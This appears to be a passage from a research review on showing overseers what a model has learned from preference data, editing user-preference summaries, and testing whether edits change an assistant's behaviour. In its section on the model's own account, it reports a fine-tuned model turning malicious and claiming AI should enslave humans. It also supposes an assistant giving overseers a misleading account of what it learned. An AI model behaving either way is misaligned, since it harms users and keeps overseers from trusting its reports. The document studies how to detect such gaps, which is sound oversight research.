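To describe preference data, Movva and colleagues convert the two responses in each pair into lists of numbers, subtract one list from the other, and train a small network to express the difference using 32 features, about four of which are active in any pair. A language model then reads examples and gives each feature a description, such as "uses emojis", but it isn't asked to guess the reasons for each choice. The researchers then estimate how much each feature changes a response's chance of being preferred, after accounting for the response's length.

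Their test of the descriptions is a useful model for other displays. A second language model receives only a description and judges which response in each of 300 new pairs has more of the feature. The researchers keep the description if these judgments have a statistically significant correlation with the feature's actual values. This threshold is low, because with 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 would be enough, and that would account for only about 3% of the variation in the feature's values.

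Across seven datasets, the features predicted people's choices with an average score of 0.672, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A conventional reward model scored 0.766. Though the list of features is short, it therefore captured about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The features also matched 60.4% of the reasons annotators had written for their choices, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features.

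An accurate description of the data can still misrepresent people's values. In one dataset, mentioning sustainability lowered a response's chance of being preferred by 34 percentage points, yet three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The researchers read the examples and found that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions people had asked. A display with the text "you dislike sustainability" would have matched the annotators' choices but been wrong about their values.

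Movva and colleagues also used their findings to correct training data. Users of LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, tended to vote against responses that refused a request, even when the other response was unsafe. The researchers reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs in which this feature was strongest and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on a safety test was 46.2%, compared with 8.9% for the original model and 25% for random guessing, and its other abilities did not change significantly.

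This is strong evidence that people can read a description of preference data, correct the data and change what a model learns from it. But the researchers overruled the people who had given the feedback rather than helping them express what they wanted. The researchers also tested the reward model itself, so the result doesn't show how much safer a chatbot trained with it would be.

### Summaries of one person's preferences

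An overseer is more likely to want a summary of their own preferences. In *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025) train a language model to summarise a user's past conversations and a reward model to score responses using that summary. The summariser receives more reward when its summary helps the reward model predict the user's choices.

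In a simulated test where each user cared about either helpfulness or honesty, accuracy rose from 58.1% with an ordinary reward model to 69.4%. That was as good as telling the reward model the user's true preference. With real users, whose preferences are more varied, it rose only from 59.8% to 62.9%.

The summary is faithful in one respect, because the reward model has no other information about the user. But the words might not have the same meaning for the reward model as for a person. Since the summariser and reward model train together, a harmless phrase could become a signal for something else. When GPT-4o wrote the summaries, a reward model trained on them reached only 59.3% in the simulated test, so training the two together clearly matters. But GPT-4o could use the trained summariser's text without special training. Its personalised responses beat its ordinary ones 72% of the time,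 according to a reward model given the users' stated preferences. Much of the information must therefore be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

A summary can also predict well while leaving a lot out. *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that one way of rewarding a summariser for prediction made it focus on users' recent activity and include little from other sources. Similarly, the summary "Rejects notes longer than two pages" might predict the manager's choices very well without mentioning that the manager reads notes on a phone.

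Nam and colleagues suggest letting users edit their summaries but don't test this. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested editing with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. Each person made 20 choices. After each choice, some people saw three statements about what the model had inferred. They could either keep or remove each statement, or move it along a five-step scale from "skip" to "love". The researchers then compared two models that learned from the same person's choices, only one of which also used the edits.

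| Task | How people edited | Change in accuracy on held-out choices (percentage points) | Preference for the summary that used the edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | Keep or remove | +4.5 | +0.47 |
| Moral dilemmas | Five-step scale | +2.3 | +0.64 |
| Films | Keep or remove | −0.7 (not significant) | +1.07 |
| Films | Five-step scale | +2.6 | +1.37 |

A positive number in the last column means people preferred the summary from the model that used their edits. They preferred it in all four conditions, including the one where the edits had not made the model more accurate. An overseer's approval of a summary is therefore poor evidence that the system behind it has improved.

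The three improvements are the best direct evidence that people can make a model more accurate by correcting its inferences in words. The edits helped most when the model had few choices to learn from, and less as it had more. But Wojtowicz and colleagues measured accuracy using choices from the same session. Someone who had just confirmed that they loved emotional films might have kept choosing them to be consistent, which would make the edits look more accurate than they were. To rule this out, the researchers would need to compare the model's predictions with choices people made before seeing any statements, or with what they watched later.

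It's also unclear how well this would work for a general chatbot. The method's ten named features captured about 15% of the variation between options in each of these two tasks. For chatbot responses, 15 features captured only 6%, and the researchers didn't test the chatbot case with people. Some of the missing variation may be irrelevant to what people prefer, but an overseer couldn't tell from the summary.

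People may also edit a summary for reasons other than a mistake by the learner. *PRISM-X* (2026) showed 530 people the instructions they had written for an AI in an earlier study and invited them to make changes. 46.8% did, although no model had inferred the instructions. If the manager changes "two pages" to "one page", the assistant may have been wrong, or the manager may have changed their mind. The learner should discount old feedback only in the second case.

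### The model's own account

A designer could instead ask the assistant what it has learned. It would probably give a sensible answer, since Wojtowicz and colleagues found that language models can reliably suggest reasonable explanations for a person's choice. But they contrast this with what models learn from training on examples. They cite experiments by Betley and colleagues in which a model trained to write insecure computer code learned something few people would take from such examples. It began to behave maliciously in unrelated conversations and even asserted that AI should enslave humans.

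A model's explanation of its training examples can be more reasonable than what it learned from them. Suppose the manager's edits have trained the assistant to shorten everything, including lists of decisions. If it can still see the edits when the manager asks about them, it might answer "you dislike padding", because any intelligent reader would infer that from them.

Overseers could check an assistant's account of what it learned from their edits by showing the same edits to a copy that hasn't trained on them and asking what they teach. If both give the same answer, the assistant's account shows nothing beyond what an outsider could guess. The account is more informative if it differs from the copy's and correctly predicts how the trained assistant behaves. An assistant that benefits from certain feedback could also give a misleading account to get it, which is another reason to check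 the account against behaviour.

### Correcting the words but not the behaviour

The manager can edit a description of the assistant's objective until it is exactly right while the assistant goes on writing the same notes. This problem doesn't arise with a robot's gaze or a predicted choice.

The effect of editing the text depends on how the text is connected to the system. If the text only reports the learner's estimate, editing it does not change the system. If the assistant reads the text before writing each set of notes, an edit can take effect immediately, but the assistant may misread it or follow habits from its training instead.

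In a third design, the learner treats the edit as evidence. Wojtowicz and colleagues choose the preferences θ that minimise

misfit to the person's choices + (μ ÷ 2) × ‖θ − θ̄‖²

plus a term that keeps the weights small. Here θ̄ is the profile implied by the edits, and μ is how strongly it counts. To see the effect, suppose that the choices alone would put the weight on completeness at 2, with a misfit of (θ − 2)² ÷ 2, and the manager edits it to 0. Leaving out the extra term, the learner settles on 2 ÷ (1 + μ). That is 1 if μ is 1, but 1.82 if μ is 0.1. A screen that displayed the manager's edit would show 0 in both cases. Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid this by building the final profile from the fitted model. A small μ can also be sensible, since people's edits may be wrong, but the manager should be able to see that the edit has only partly taken effect.

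Services that recommend films, products or articles already let people edit descriptions of their tastes. *SteerEval* (2026) notes that earlier research on such profiles largely assumed that an edit would change the recommendations. *TEARS* (2024) introduced tests of this assumption for large corrections, small corrections and temporary instructions. In a working service, one component finds possible items, another ranks them and others deliver them, so an edit that reaches only the ranking can't bring up an item that the first component never found. *CLEAR* (2026) addresses this by carrying the user's edit through all these stages and giving it priority over the inferred profile.

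In *Bridging Personalization and Control in Scientific Personalized Search* (2024), two computer scientists improved search results across 45 queries by editing users' profiles. But they were standing in for the users, and the researchers had selected queries likely to benefit from personalisation.

A test of faithfulness has to compare the description with what the system does. Before any editing, someone who has read only the description could predict which of two sets of notes the assistant would choose. The prediction should be scored against the assistant's choice rather than the manager's, because a description can fit the manager perfectly and the assistant hardly at all. If the reader predicts no better than someone who hasn't seen the description, the description gives the manager no useful information about the assistant.

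To test an edit, the manager could judge 40 pairs of notes blind, and the developer could keep those judgments out of training. In half the pairs, both versions list every decision and the manager prefers the shorter one. In the other half, the shorter version leaves out a decision and the manager prefers the longer one. The manager then changes the profile from "wants every decision listed" to "wants every decision listed as briefly as possible". The table uses made-up numbers to show how often the assistant might choose the same notes as the manager.

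| Pairs kept out of training | Before the edit | Only the words changed | The edit worked | The edit went too far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions are complete | 6 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| The shorter version leaves out a decision | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

The second row matters because an assistant that always picked the shorter notes would get a perfect score in the first. Movva and colleagues did a similar check by testing their reward model's other abilities as well as its safety. *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (2026) checked for unwanted changes by having two language models judge whether edits to shoppers' profiles had left the rest of the text intact. The models judged that at least 98% of edits of each type had. This shows that the edits were precise, but even precise edits to the text can have unexpected effects on the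 recommendations.

The pairs should cover different kinds of meeting, in case the edit works only for meetings like the ones the manager had in mind. As a control, the developer could also reword the profile without changing its meaning. If that changes the assistant's choices as much as the real edit did, the assistant is reacting to the wording rather than the manager's correction.

For a chatbot, the developer should run the test on its finished responses, since a change in the reward model's scores may not carry over to them. If the assistant can read the edited profile, asking it to describe the manager's preferences again wouldn't be a test, because it could repeat the manager's words.

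If the assistant fails the test, the developer can give the edit more weight or turn it into new training examples. Neither will help if the assistant cannot represent the feature the manager named, just as Huang and colleagues' learner couldn't learn a rule about shape from more lessons.
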